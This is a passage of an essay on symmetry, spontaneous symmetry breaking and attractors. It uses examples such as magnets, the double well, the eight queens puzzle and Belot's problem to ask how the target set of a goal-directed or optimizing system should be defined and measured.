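because in an infinite magnet any field, however weak, aligns everything, and the alignment remains as the field fades to nothing. The order matters only because the size becomes infinite. In a finite magnet, a sufficiently weak field has almost no effect.

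Their other example is a pencil balanced on its tip. A perfectly upright pencil would stay up however much we sharpened it, while an infinitely sharp one would fall at the slightest lean. No real pencil is perfectly upright or infinitely sharp, but the sharper a pencil is, the less it has to lean before it falls, and past some point nobody can balance it.

### Whether finite quantum systems break symmetry

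Quantum tunneling, like heat, can undo a choice, because it lets a particle pass through a hill without the energy to climb it. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) uses the example of ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at its tip and three hydrogen atoms at its base. The nitrogen tunnels through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A truly unchanging state of the molecule is an equal combination of the two pyramids, and it has the full symmetry of the law. According to Anderson, hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of this rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting, and sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do.

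The *Stanford Encyclopedia* concludes that, strictly speaking, spontaneous symmetry breaking does not occur in finite quantum systems, because tunnelling always connects the matching states. *Emergent phenomena in Nature* (2022) similarly limits it, in the mathematical sense, to classical systems and infinite quantum ones. But every actual magnet is finite, and magnets do have north poles. This conflicts with the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect is not physically real if it disappears when we drop an idealisation such as infinite size.

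Landsman (2013) answers in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* that the effect does not disappear. As a quantum system grows, its lowest-energy state becomes exponentially sensitive to small asymmetries in its surroundings, so a large finite system already settles on one side. Beekman and colleagues calculate how little asymmetry a solid object needs to settle in one place. The law for a cubic centimetre of iron in empty space is the same at every position, and the iron's lowest-energy state is spread over all of space. A force that grows by 10⁻²¹ newtons per centimetre, about the weakest anyone could measure, confines that state to about 2 × 10⁻¹² metres, a hundredth of the spacing between the iron's atoms.

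This answer removes most of the conflict. The infinite system is an accurate guide to large finite ones. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026) also illustrates this with a magnet's response to a field near the temperature at which it loses its magnetisation. The response is infinite only in an infinite magnet, but the curves for large finite magnets are otherwise almost identical. The infinite limit adds permanence, whereas a finite system stays in an end state only for some period of time, even if that period is longer than the age of the universe.

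### Goldstone modes

In large systems, the flat direction along the rim corresponds to low-energy waves. In a magnet, for example, the direction of magnetisation can turn gradually one way and then back along the magnet's length. If this wave is long, neighbouring parts are almost aligned, so it takes very little energy. Physicists call such waves Goldstone modes, and they include spin waves in magnets and sound waves in crystals.

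Under Goldstone's theorem, a system that spontaneously breaks a continuous symmetry has a kind of wave, called a Goldstone mode, whose energy falls to zero as its wavelength grows. The version that Beekman and colleagues give assumes that the symmetry acts in the same way everywhere, and that the system has no long-range forces and keeps some regularity in space. A system that breaks only a reflection symmetry, like the double well, has no Goldstone mode, because no flat path connects its end states. If a field tilts the system, the waves still exist, but even the longest ones require some energy, just as the tilted rim has a small curvature.

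Friction changes how these waves move. *Excitations in a non-equilibrium Bose-Einstein condensate of exciton-polaritons* studies a fluid of particles that are part light and part matter, which are constantly lost and must be replaced. The fluid has a phase, an angle that can take any value, like the ball's position on the rim. In a similar fluid without losses, a disturbance of the phase travels as sound, but here a long-wavelength disturbance spreads out and fades without travelling.

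Beekman and colleagues describe single points on the circle as stable because they are discussing systems with many parts, where a disturbance normally affects only a few parts at a time. This explains the apparent conflict with the result for the ball. Suppose a million arrows are aligned, each turning at a rate proportional to the pull of its neighbours, and one is pushed 60 degrees out of line. The pulls between neighbours are equal and opposite, so they cannot change the average direction, and the arrows line up again only 60 millionths of a degree from where they began. A single direction therefore very nearly passes the perturbation test when the pushes are local. But a push that turned all the arrows together by 60 degrees would meet no resistance, and the new direction would remain.

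## Is the target one attractor, one orbit or the whole set of acceptable end states?

For the Mexican hat, the smallest possible target set is the whole circle of the rim. When end states are separate from one another, we could define the target in three ways. It could be the one attractor the system reached, which makes every attractor a separate target. It could be that attractor's orbit, which includes every copy that the symmetries produce. Or it could be every end state that meets some standard of acceptability, whether or not a symmetry connects them.

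The set of acceptable end states can be larger than an orbit, smaller than one or the same as one. A user who accepts any root of the polynomial with roots 0, 1 and 2+i accepts three orbits, while a user who wants the positive square root of 2 accepts half an orbit. In Xie's four-well system, a user who accepts any well accepts exactly one orbit if we use all eight symmetries.

Under Flint's definition, the target set can be larger than one orbit, because a disturbance may send a system to a different member of the set. This can happen in a valley with several low points, which need not match, or with a growing tree. A tree that loses branches still grows to full size, though its final shape changes, and a tree felled at the base can sprout a new trunk. No symmetry turns one full-grown tree into another. But the definition gives no rule for which end states belong together.

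### When every attractor counts

Without such a rule, every system with several attractors has a single goal, because we can put all the attractors into the target set. Any state that leads to some attractor then leads to the target set, whether it is a starting state or the result of a disturbance. For example, a game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, given rules that stop it going on forever. Two players of any skill would therefore form a system whose goal is a finished game.

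Pooling end states in this way even admits the billiard table, which Flint excluded. The target set would contain every arrangement in which all the balls are still. Sixteen balls have 32 position coordinates and 32 velocity coordinates, if we ignore spin. The velocities are all zero in this set, so it has no volume in the state space. Friction brings the table back to the set after every disturbance. But the balls can rest almost anywhere, so if we describe the table by positions alone, the target set is no smaller than the basin.

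Philosophers met a similar difficulty with single end states. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* examines theories on which a system is goal-directed if it can reach a state from many starting points and returns to that state when deflected. A marble in a bowl meets both conditions. Ernest Nagel warned that a concept covering nearly every process would be superfluous. Requiring at least two independent restoring forces does not solve the problem, because a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet has two.

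Bedau adds that these theories assign the wrong goal to a broken system, because they take its goal from whatever state it now maintains. Pooling the end states causes a different error, because it counts the breakdown as a success. A steam engine with a governor returns to its set speed after a small disturbance, but once it stalls, it stays stalled. If the target set includes both end states, a stalled engine has met its goal.

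We could avoid this by pooling only end states connected by a symmetry of the dynamics, since no such symmetry turns a running engine into a stalled one. Or we could require a standard for which end states are good. Bedau favours the second option, arguing that the theories fail because they leave out value. But the standard can't simply be human interest in an end state. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not make the marble and bowl goal-directed, and undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody.

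### Ninety-two solutions to one puzzle

The eight queens puzzle shows that limiting the target to one orbit is too strict. The task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The 92 solutions form twelve orbits under the eight symmetries of a square. Eleven of the orbits contain eight solutions each. The twelfth contains only four, because a half-turn leaves each of its members unchanged. One of these four has its queens in rows 3, 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 4 and 6 of successive columns.

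A program can solve the eight queens puzzle by repair. It starts with eight queens on the board, counts the pairs that attack each other, and keeps moving queens to squares where they cause fewer conflicts. If someone moves three queens during the run, the program continues from the new arrangement and may finish in a different orbit. Counting one goal per attractor would give this program at least 92 goals, and counting one per orbit would give it at least 12. But all 92 solutions would equally satisfy anyone who asked for one, and the program's measure, the number of conflicts, is zero for each.

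Some of the program's end states must stay out of the target set. The repair rule can end on a board where queens still attack each other but no single move reduces the number of conflicts. Programmers then restart the program from another arrangement. Each mirror image of a stuck board is also stuck, so the board's symmetries cannot separate stuck boards from solutions, but the conflict count can because it is zero only for solutions.

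If a symmetry only has to preserve the score, a defender of the orbit can use a larger group of symmetries to put all 92 solutions into one orbit. But being in the same orbit would then mean only having the same score. Swapping two solutions from different orbits and leaving every other arrangement alone is such a symmetry, because the swap is reversible and maps each arrangement to one with the same number of conflicts. Any two states with equal scores can be swapped in the same way.

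Rotations and reflections preserve both the score of an arrangement and which arrangements are one move apart. They are therefore also symmetries of the repair process, provided that queens can move to any free square and the program breaks ties at random. Arrangements in the same orbit are then equally easy to reach from starts related by the same rotation or reflection, which equal scores alone would not guarantee.

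In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) restricts goals further by requiring that describing something as having preferences shorten the total description of what it does. "No two queens attack each other" is much shorter than a list of 92 boards, whereas a target set of unrelated end states would need a list. "All the balls are still" is also short, so this requirement alone does not exclude the billiard balls. Yudkowsky also requires that no better description make the preferences unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without attributing a preference to it. Friction explains the still billiard balls equally well, but it also explains the ball at the bottom of a well, so this standard excludes many systems that Flint's definition includes.

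### Pushing a system to another end state

Experiments can help show whether a system treats two end states as interchangeable. The simplest is to move the system from one to the other and see whether it goes back.

A ball alone in a double well stays at the bottom of the right-hand well because that state is an attractor, and a stalled engine stays stalled for the same reason. Every attractor passes the test of whether the system stays in its state, so passing it is no evidence that two attractors form one goal.

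The test is more informative when part of the system can undo the push. Flint describes a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. Suppose the valley has two matching wells and we move the ball from the left one to the right one. A robot that carries it back treats the wells differently. We could test Flint's building crew in a similar way by replacing the finished house with its mirror image. The crew would start rebuilding if it followed the blueprint strictly, but would move in if it wanted only a place to live.

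The result depends on which parts of the system we change. The robot's memory may contain the instruction "left". If we move only the ball, the robot puts it back. If we also change the instruction to "right", the robot leaves the ball alone. Flint calls a system retargetable when a microscopic change, such as changing this instruction, gives it a different target without making it less robust. When the dynamics are symmetric, transforming the whole system, including its memory, turns one end state into another, so the system stays where we put it. We can see that the robot distinguishes the wells only if we move the ball without changing the memory.

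### Tilting the double well

A tilt makes one end state slightly better than the other. On the rim of the Mexican hat, even the faintest tilt eventually moves the ball, but in the double well the hill can hold it back. If we add −hx to the height V = −x²/2 + x⁴/4, the ball's velocity becomes x − x³ + h. Between the left well and the hilltop, the untilted slope pulls the ball to the left. This pull is strongest at x = −1/√3, where it equals

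2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385.

A ball in the left well stays on the left under any rightward tilt below 0.385. Above that value, the left well disappears and the ball slides to the right. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* (Berglund and Gentz, 2001) covers the case where a strong tilt slowly alternates in direction. The ball's position then depends on the tilt's history as well as its current value, an effect called hysteresis.

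A tilt of 0.05 makes the right well deeper than the left by 0.1, but a ball in the left well only shifts from −1 to about −0.974. At a tilt of 0.38, the difference in depth is about 0.74, three times the height of the original hill, and the ball still does not cross. A ball may therefore stay in a well that is much shallower than the other.

We can separate the effect of the hill from a difference between the wells by tilting in both directions. Suppose the system already has a hidden tilt of 0.1 to the right. Moving the ball out of the right well then takes an added leftward tilt of 0.385 + 0.1 = 0.485, and moving it out of the left well takes an added rightward tilt of 0.385 − 0.1 = 0.285. The hidden tilt is half the difference between these thresholds, so the thresholds are equal when the wells match.

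Noise allows a weaker tilt to have an effect. With D = 0.05, the ball occasionally crosses the hill, and its long-run share of time at each position is proportional to e^(−V/D). This favours the bottom of the right well over the bottom of the left by a factor of e^(0.1/0.05) = e² ≈ 7.4. The right well is slightly narrower, which lowers the overall odds to about 7 to 1. If the left well had been 0.2 deeper before the tilt, the ball would still spend more time there after it.

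These odds appear only after many crossings. Under this tilt, the Kramers formula that Berglund reviews gives a mean time of about 260 time units to leave the left well and about 1,800 to return. Halving the noise raises the odds to about 50 to 1, but the ball then takes about 15,000 time units to leave the left well, so a short experiment with weak noise will usually show no response.

### Adding a small bonus

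If an agent chooses between end states, we can replace the tilt with a bonus. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) proposed this as a test of indifference, since someone who regards two acts as equivalent would presumably take whichever one came with an arbitrarily small bonus. Savage saw that the test partly begs the question, because the tester must already know what this person would count as a small bonus. But he objected more strongly to relying on people's reports of their feelings, and wanted decisions to reveal preferences, at least in principle.

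If an agent's preferences are symmetric, we can conclude without a test that it prefers neither the left end state nor the right one to the other. Let g be the reflection that exchanges left and right, and suppose that whenever the agent prefers x to y, it also prefers gx to gy. If it preferred the left end state to the right one, it would also have to prefer the right one to the left one, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a preference for the right. This does not prove that the agent is indifferent, because it may be unable to rank the two.

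The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses an argument from small improvements to distinguish these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
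3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either, since any improvement to one of two equally good options would make it the better one.

The argument predates its name. According to the encyclopedia, Savage's work contains a hint of a version about preferences, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. Savage was tempted to allow for pairs of acts that a person cannot compare, but guessed that this would prove a "blind alley".

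Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. The encyclopedia describes how Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. This last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang holds that one small step in a single respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so every sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo, is also comparable with Mozart. Others reply that one of the three ordinary relations holds between such options, but that it is indeterminate which, because "better" is vague. Still others reply that we don't know enough to compare them.

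Mirror-image end states rarely raise this difficulty, because it usually comes from options that are good in different ways, but symmetry does not rule it out. Suppose a parent can rescue only one of two identical twins. Swapping the twins leaves the choice unchanged, yet offering the parent a pound to rescue a particular one would not settle it. The parent may be unable to rank the two rescues, or may refuse to let money count in such a decision. In either case, the parent's failure to respond to the offer does not show that one twin matters more.

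An agent may also ignore a bonus because it is smaller than the penalty for moving. Suppose a robot parked at one of two charging stations moves from left to right for any bonus above 7 units, and from right to left for any bonus above 3. If the penalty for moving is c and the left station is better by d, then c + d = 7 and c − d = 3, so c = 5 and d = 2. This is the same calculation as for the two thresholds of the tilted well, with the penalty for moving in place of the hill.

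An inability to rank the stations could also produce thresholds in both directions. To test for this, we can add 2 units to the right station to cancel the left one's advantage, then start the robot halfway between them, where both take equal effort to reach. If the thresholds came only from the effort of moving, any further bonus to one station, however small, should determine which one the robot chooses. If the robot cannot rank the stations, a small bonus will have no reliable effect on its choice.

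Another method is to let people select more than one option. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that did this to separate strict preference, indifference and indecision, which look the same when everyone has to name exactly one option. Someone who selects two options together gives more direct evidence of indifference than someone who names one and ignores a bonus on the other.

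### Picking without a preference

An agent that is indifferent between end states still has to end up in one of them. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in their paper "Picking and Choosing". In their definition, as quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical and they take one option anyway.

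In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of candies that look identical to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have a reason to take a candy but no reason to take the particular one you end up with. If we inferred your goal from the end state alone, we would conclude that you wanted that particular candy. Ullmann-Margalit calls such decisions "small" only because the reasons for each option balance. The stakes can still be high, as they are for the parent of the twins.

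The economist Murray Rothbard denied that anyone's actions could demonstrate indifference. He argued that every action expresses a definite preference and that a truly indifferent person could not choose at all, in a passage that Hoppe quotes and endorses in *A Note on Preference and Indifference in Economic Analysis*. A single action is poor evidence of indifference, because someone who takes the left of two candies may have wanted that one. A series of actions can be better evidence. If you take the left candy when it comes with a penny and the right one when the penny moves there, any preference you had for either was worth less than a penny. Rothbard's claim is more plausible if we describe the action more broadly. Taking a candy does show that you preferred a candy to none, but it doesn't show whether you cared which one you took.

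How often someone takes each option is not a reliable measure of preference either. When a supermarket displayed identical items in four rows, shoppers took 71 per cent of their purchases from the middle two, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if they had no tendency towards the middle. A small discount on the end rows would show whether shoppers cared about the position or just reached for the middle. Similarly, in a system without choices, most random starts can lead to an attractor with a large basin even if it is no better an end state than the others.

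### The effect on measured optimization

The choice of target set changes how much optimization a system appears to perform. Yudkowsky measures optimization in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number that are at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

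MathWorks' *Rubik's Cube Superflips and God's Number* (2022) puts the number of positions of a Rubik's cube at over 4.3 × 10¹⁹. That count ignores how we hold the cube. Any of the six faces can point down, and any of the four side faces can then point towards us, so there are 24 ways to hold it. If the state includes the way we hold the cube, there are 24 times as many states, and 24 of them are solved.

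If all 24 orientations of a solved Rubik's cube are accepted, the score is log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 65.2 bits. If only one is accepted, perhaps because a display case requires the white face on top and the red face in front, the score is about 69.8 bits, which is higher by log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. Leaving the cube's overall orientation out of the state also gives 65.2 bits, because this divides both the number of states and the number of solved states by 24. Treating an orbit as one point therefore gives the same score here as accepting all its members.

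For the eight queens, the score depends on which solutions we accept and on which arrangements we count as possible:

| Possible arrangements | One solution | One orbit of eight | Any of the 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens on any eight squares (4,426,165,368) | 32.0 bits | 29.0 bits | 25.5 bits |
| One queen in each column (16,777,216) | 24.0 bits | 21.0 bits | 17.5 bits |
| One queen in each row and column (40,320) | 15.3 bits | 12.3 bits | 8.8 bits |

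The same solved board can thus score from 8.8 to 32 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure seems to depend mainly on the size of the problem space and that it ignores how many attempts the solver made. The table supports the first complaint. The differences between columns are more stable because the size of the space cancels out. Accepting a whole orbit of eight instead of one member always lowers the score by 3 bits, and accepting all 92 solutions lowers it by about 6.5.

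With a continuous symmetry, even this difference depends on the tolerance we choose. Suppose a ball on the Mexican hat succeeds if it stops within a distance ε of its target. If the rim has radius 1, the acceptable region around the whole rim has an area of about 4πε, which is 4/ε times the area πε² around a single point. Accepting the whole rim therefore gives about 8.6 fewer bits than accepting one point when ε is 0.01, and 12 fewer when it is 0.001. The difference grows without limit as ε shrinks.

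*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* argues that target sets should be compared by probability rather than size. A square-root program may take every positive number to a small interval around the root, but that interval contains as many numbers as the whole basin. If a system was likely to end up in the target set anyway, reaching it required no optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accordingly uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action.

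A default distribution partly solves the pooling problem. Suppose a ball released at random in a double well is equally likely to settle in either well. A robot that always puts it in the left well scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit if only the left well counts. If both wells count, the robot scores 0, because the ball would have reached one of them without help. Two chess players also score 0 for finishing their game if any game would have ended anyway. If the default is to put the queens on random squares, the eight-queens program still scores 25.5 bits with all 92 solutions in its target set.

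The score still depends on the default, which is hard to specify for a ball with no robot. We could assume that without the slope the ball would be equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Coming to rest within 0.01 of the bottom of either well then scores about 6.6 bits. If the default is instead the ball's ordinary motion on the slope, the same outcome scores 0.

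## Does a symmetry show that two end states are really the same state?

We would not have to decide how to group matching end states if they were really one state described in two ways. Physicists and philosophers often draw this conclusion from a symmetry. For example, Newton's laws would still hold if everything in the universe moved five miles per hour faster to the north, and no experiment could reveal the change. The usual conclusion is that speed through space itself does not exist, so the two universes are one universe described twice. If every symmetry justified this step, the two wells would be a single end state, and a ball could not have two goals.

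### Belot's problem

Belot (2013), in *Symmetry and Equivalence*, shows that the step leads to absurd results under the simplest definition of a symmetry. A solution of a theory is a complete history that its laws allow, such as one possible motion of a planet. Belot considers two principles that philosophers often seem to assume:

1. A symmetry of a theory is any reversible transformation that turns solutions into solutions.
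2. A symmetry connects two solutions if and only if they are physically equivalent, meaning that each represents any given situation as well as the other does.

For any two solutions, there is a transformation that swaps them and leaves everything else alone. It turns solutions into solutions, so by principle 1 it is a symmetry, and by principle 2 the two solutions are equivalent. Since this holds for any pair, all the solutions of a theory are equivalent. The theory would then be useless, because a planet circling its star would be equivalent to one falling straight into it.

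Requiring the transformation to be smooth hardly helps. For three bodies with different masses that attract one another by gravity, the possible motions form a smooth space with 18 dimensions, and some smooth rearrangement of that space takes any motion to any other. Belot therefore turns to narrower definitions that mathematicians and physicists use:

| Kind of symmetry | What it requires | Problem |
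|---|---|---|
| Classical | A smooth change of the theory's variables, such as time and position | Connects any two motions of a mass on a spring |
| Generalized | The same, but the change may also depend on rates of change | Includes every classical symmetry, so has the same problem |
| Non-local | The same, but the change may also depend on integrals, such as totals over all of space | Connects any two motions of a planet around a star |
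| Variational | Preserves the Lagrangian, a function that encodes the difference between kinetic and potential energy | Connects any two motions of a mass on a spring |
| Hamiltonian | Preserves the energy and the geometry of the state space | Connects a circular path around a star with a long, thin one |

The mass on a spring is easy to check. Without friction, and in suitable units, its position at time t is

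x = A cos t + B sin t,

where A and B can be any numbers. Adding 3 cos t to such a motion only changes A to A + 3, so the result is another possible motion. This is a smooth change of the position variable, which makes it a classical symmetry. It turns a mass that stays at rest forever (A = B = 0) into one that forever swings 3 units to either side.

Belot points out that the same trick works for other equations whose solutions we can add together, including the heat equation. An insulated metal rod that obeys this equation always settles at a uniform temperature, and adding 500 degrees everywhere turns any solution into another. So a symmetry of the dynamics connects a rod settled at 20°C with one settled at 520°C.

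Hamiltonian symmetries avoid some of these results because they cannot change the energy, but they can still connect clearly different motions. The energy of a planet moving around a fixed star depends only on the length of its ellipse's major axis, the longest line across the ellipse. A planet on a circle of radius 1 therefore has the same energy as one whose distance from the star varies between 0.1 and 1.9, and a Hamiltonian symmetry connects the two motions.

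The Hamiltonian definition is also too narrow. Making everything move five miles per hour faster is the standard example of a change that makes no physical difference, but it changes the kinetic energy, so it is not a Hamiltonian symmetry.

Belot challenges readers to find a formal definition that makes principle 2 true, and is not optimistic that one exists.

### Preserving appearances

Dasgupta (2016) argues in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)* that the reasoning about speed depends on our inability to detect speed through space, not on a purely formal definition of symmetry. Suppose a device is meant to display "at rest" when it is at rest in space itself and "moving" when it is not. In one universe, it displays "at rest". A second universe is the same except that everything moves faster by the same amount. The laws still hold there, and every object has the same position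 relative to every other, including the dots on the screen. The device therefore still displays "at rest" although it is moving, so it does not work. Dasgupta adds that, other things being equal, we should prefer theories without undetectable features.

This argument requires the transformed universe to look the same as the original, but preserving the laws does not guarantee that. Dasgupta therefore proposes an epistemic definition, in which a symmetry must preserve both the laws and how things appear to observers. Belot's counterexamples fail under this definition because a still mass looks different from a swinging one.

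Dasgupta also shows that equivariance, the definition of symmetric dynamics we have used so far, is not enough to establish that two states are the same. For example, a state with one particle at rest and a state with two massless particles at rest both never change, so swapping them and then waiting gives the same result as waiting and then swapping them. The swap is therefore equivariant, even though the two states have different numbers of particles.

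We might instead list the physical properties that a symmetry must preserve, such as the distances between objects. Dasgupta objects that this is circular, because physicists often learn which properties belong on the list by studying symmetries. The epistemic definition avoids the list but needs an account of when two situations look the same, which Dasgupta only outlines. One suggestion is that a symmetry must preserve the correctness of ordinary reports such as "The trolley travelled two metres", which people can check without a theory of what space is.

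Two states can be different even if they are related by a symmetry that preserves both laws and appearances. Dasgupta discusses an example from the philosopher David Baker, in which two kinds of particle, Aons and Bons, behave identically except under certain rare conditions. If every particle that never meets those conditions changed kind, the laws would still hold and everything would look the same, but an Aon that never meets the conditions is still not a Bon. Dasgupta answers that we can detect the difference between Aons and Bons in general, so we have good evidence that it is real even when it never shows.

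### Naming what each symmetry preserves

Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, argues that Belot's problem comes from using "symmetry" for transformations that preserve the laws, transformations that preserve what we can observe, and transformations that preserve both. In a talk with the same title, Fletcher (2021) sets out the reasoning. If a transformation preserves the laws and everything observable but changes some property, then that property is undetectable, and other things being equal we should prefer an interpretation without it. Belot's swap of two arbitrary solutions preserves only the laws, so it doesn't support this conclusion.

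Fletcher doubts that we can settle what is observable before we have a theory. If we accept "My only firecracker went off at point p" as a report of an observation, no transformation that moves p can be a symmetry. We could exclude such reports, but doing so already assumes something about what points in space are. Fletcher instead suggests proposing a theory along with a list of its observable properties, testing both by argument and experiment, and revising them as needed.

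The history of mirror symmetry fits this approach. Until 1956, physicists commonly assumed that no experiment could reveal an absolute difference between left and right. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues then found one in the radioactive decay of cobalt-60. Because of that experiment, physicists had to stop treating every process and its mirror image as physically equivalent, although the mathematics of reflection had not changed.

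When the reasoning justifies merging states, Fletcher describes two ways to do it. We can form the quotient, as we did with the two square roots, or keep all the copies and treat them as structurally identical. Keeping the copies is easier to undo if the symmetry turns out to be only approximate, as mirror symmetry did.

Fletcher's reply answers the argument from arbitrary swaps but not Belot's challenge, because formal considerations alone do not determine what is observable. Fletcher also gives up half of principle 2. Two physically equivalent solutions must agree on everything observable, but Fletcher accepts that solutions connected by a symmetry of both the laws and the observations can still represent different situations. Such a symmetry is a reason to look for a theory without the difference, but it does not prove that the difference is absent.

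### Whole universes and parts of them

Luc (2022), in *Arguments from scientific practice in the debate about the physical equivalence of symmetry-related models*, defends the inference that symmetry-related descriptions represent the same state, but only for descriptions of entire universes. Belot's counterexamples appeal to how scientists use their theories. For example, physicists distinguish a still mass on a spring from an oscillating one, so the two solutions apparently represent different situations, even though a symmetry relates them. Luc replies that physicists draw this distinction when they describe a part of the world, and that no successful prediction has come from treating a single mass on a spring as the whole universe. Luc sets seven conditions that such a counterexample must meet and finds that no published example meets them all.

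Luc adds that the symmetry disappears once the model includes something to measure the swing against, such as a rod. This is true only if the extra object interacts with the mass. If the rod lies beside the spring without touching anything, doubling the swing and leaving the rod unchanged still turns each possible history into a possible history. A bell placed 2 units from the centre removes the symmetry, because a mass that swings 1.5 units never reaches the bell, but doubling the swing to 3 would carry the mass through it.

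Luc argues that these examples fail to refute the claim that symmetry implies sameness for whole universes, but does not claim to have proved it. Luc also concedes that symmetry does not imply sameness for parts of the world, since even a simple shift in position can change where a system is relative to a laboratory or an observer. This concession matters more for goals, because balls, thermostats and computer programs are all parts of the world, so Luc's defence does not cover them.

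### Many labels for one state

Some symmetries do connect different descriptions of a single state. Physicists call these gauge symmetries. For example, they often calculate a magnetic field from a quantity called the vector potential. Adding the slope of any smooth function of position to the potential at each point leaves the field unchanged, so infinitely many potentials describe the same field. Similarly, 20°C and 68°F describe the same temperature, so a heater that keeps a room at 20°C does not have a second goal of keeping it at 68°F. Some researchers regard the reordered weights of a neural network as redundant descriptions too.

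A magnet is in a different state for each direction it can be magnetized in. Turning all the small magnets inside it by 90 degrees does not change their energy, but a compass beside the magnet would turn. The rotation also has to turn every part of the magnet by the same angle, whereas a gauge transformation can make a different change at each point.

A magnet's symmetry breaks spontaneously when the magnet settles on a direction. In 1975, Shmuel Elitzur proved that a gauge symmetry cannot break in this way. We can see why in a simple model, a large square grid in which each link between neighbouring points has the value +1 or −1. The energy depends only on the product of the four values around each small square. If we reverse the sign of all four links that meet at one point, the energy stays the same, because each square touching that point has exactly two of those links and so its product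 doesn't change. We can do this at any point without changing the rest of the grid, so it is a gauge symmetry.

To test for spontaneous symmetry breaking, we add a tilt, as we did for the magnet. Let each link with the value +1 lower the energy by h, and each link with the value −1 raise it by h. Then group all the possible arrangements into pairs that differ only by a reversal at one chosen point. A link that meets this point is +1 in one member of each pair and −1 in the other. Reversing a link changes the energy by 2h, so the two arrangements differ by at most 8h. At temperature T, measured in units of energy, one of them is at most e^(8h/T) times as likely as the other. The average value of the link therefore satisfies

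|average| ≤ tanh(4h/T).

If h is a hundredth of T, this limit is about 0.04. It shrinks to zero with h and does not depend on the size of the grid, so enlarging the grid never makes a weak tilt decisive. In an infinite magnet, by contrast, even the weakest field determines the direction.

Elitzur's theorem affects the best-known use of the Mexican hat, the theory of the Higgs field. Gauge transformations connect the points on the hat's rim, so when physicists describe the field as settling at one of them, as they often do, they are only choosing a convention for describing the field. Without such a convention, the field's average value is zero. The same hat can therefore represent many end states in a magnet but only one in the Higgs field. The known proofs of the theorem replace continuous space with a grid, but nobody has found a continuous theory that violates it.

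The theorem also implies that if a system breaks a symmetry spontaneously, the symmetry is not a gauge symmetry of this kind, so the end states are different states. But a symmetry that isn't spontaneously broken can also relate different states. For example, a hot magnet has no preferred direction, but turning the small magnets inside it still changes its state.

### A warm room and a burnt-down house

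An invented system with six states shows what this means for goals. State 1 leads to 2, which leads to 3, and state 4 leads to 5, which leads to 6. States 3 and 6 never change. In state 1, someone has turned on the heating in a cold room. In state 2 the room is warming up, and in state 3 it is at 20°C. In state 4 a candle has set fire to a curtain, in state 5 the house is burning, and in state 6 it has burnt down.

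Now we swap 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6. If we start at 2, swapping takes us to 5 and the next step takes us to 6. If we take the step first, we reach 3, and swapping then takes us to 6. The two orders agree for every other starting state too, so the swap is a symmetry of the dynamics. It puts the warm room and the burnt-down house in the same orbit.

This system has six possible histories, one for each starting state, and we can rearrange them in 720 ways. By Belot's principle 1, all 720 rearrangements are symmetries. Equivariance is stricter and leaves only two, the swap and the transformation that changes nothing. It rules out swapping 3 and 6 alone, because state 2 would still lead to 3 when it should lead to 6. Under equivariance, a symmetry can exchange two attractors only if it also moves the states that lead to them. But equivariance still allows the swap, which exchanges a comfortable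 room for a ruin.

A more detailed description can remove a symmetry, but it does not always do so. If the six-state description of the house also included the temperature of every wall, the swap would no longer be a symmetry. But the heat equation gives the temperature at every point of the rod, and its symmetry still connects 20°C with 520°C.

Including disturbances can also show that the end states differ. A careless person with a candle can take the system from 3 to 4. The swap would turn this into a disturbance from 6 to 1, but a single accident cannot rebuild a house. Flint's definition of an optimizing system depends on how the system responds to disturbances, so leaving them out can make two targets look more alike than they are. But we cannot tell which end state anyone wanted from which disturbances are possible.

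### What else the symmetry must preserve

Suppose v(x) measures how good end state x is by the standard that defines the goal. For a symmetry g of the dynamics to show that two end states meet the goal equally well, it must also satisfy

v(gx) = v(x)

for every end state x. If the goal is a comfortable room, v might be 1 for state 3 and 0 for state 6, so the swap fails. It passes for someone who only wanted events to come to a stop, because v is then the same for both.

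Dasgupta's requirement that a symmetry preserve appearances would be too strict for goals. A ball in the left well looks different from a ball in the right well, but someone who wanted it at the bottom of either would be equally satisfied. The requirement can also be too lax if appearances include only what has happened so far. Two sealed parachutes, one packed correctly and one not, can look and behave alike on a shelf for years. Like the Aons and Bons, they differ in what they would do under conditions that may never arise, and that difference matters to anyone who wanted a working parachute.

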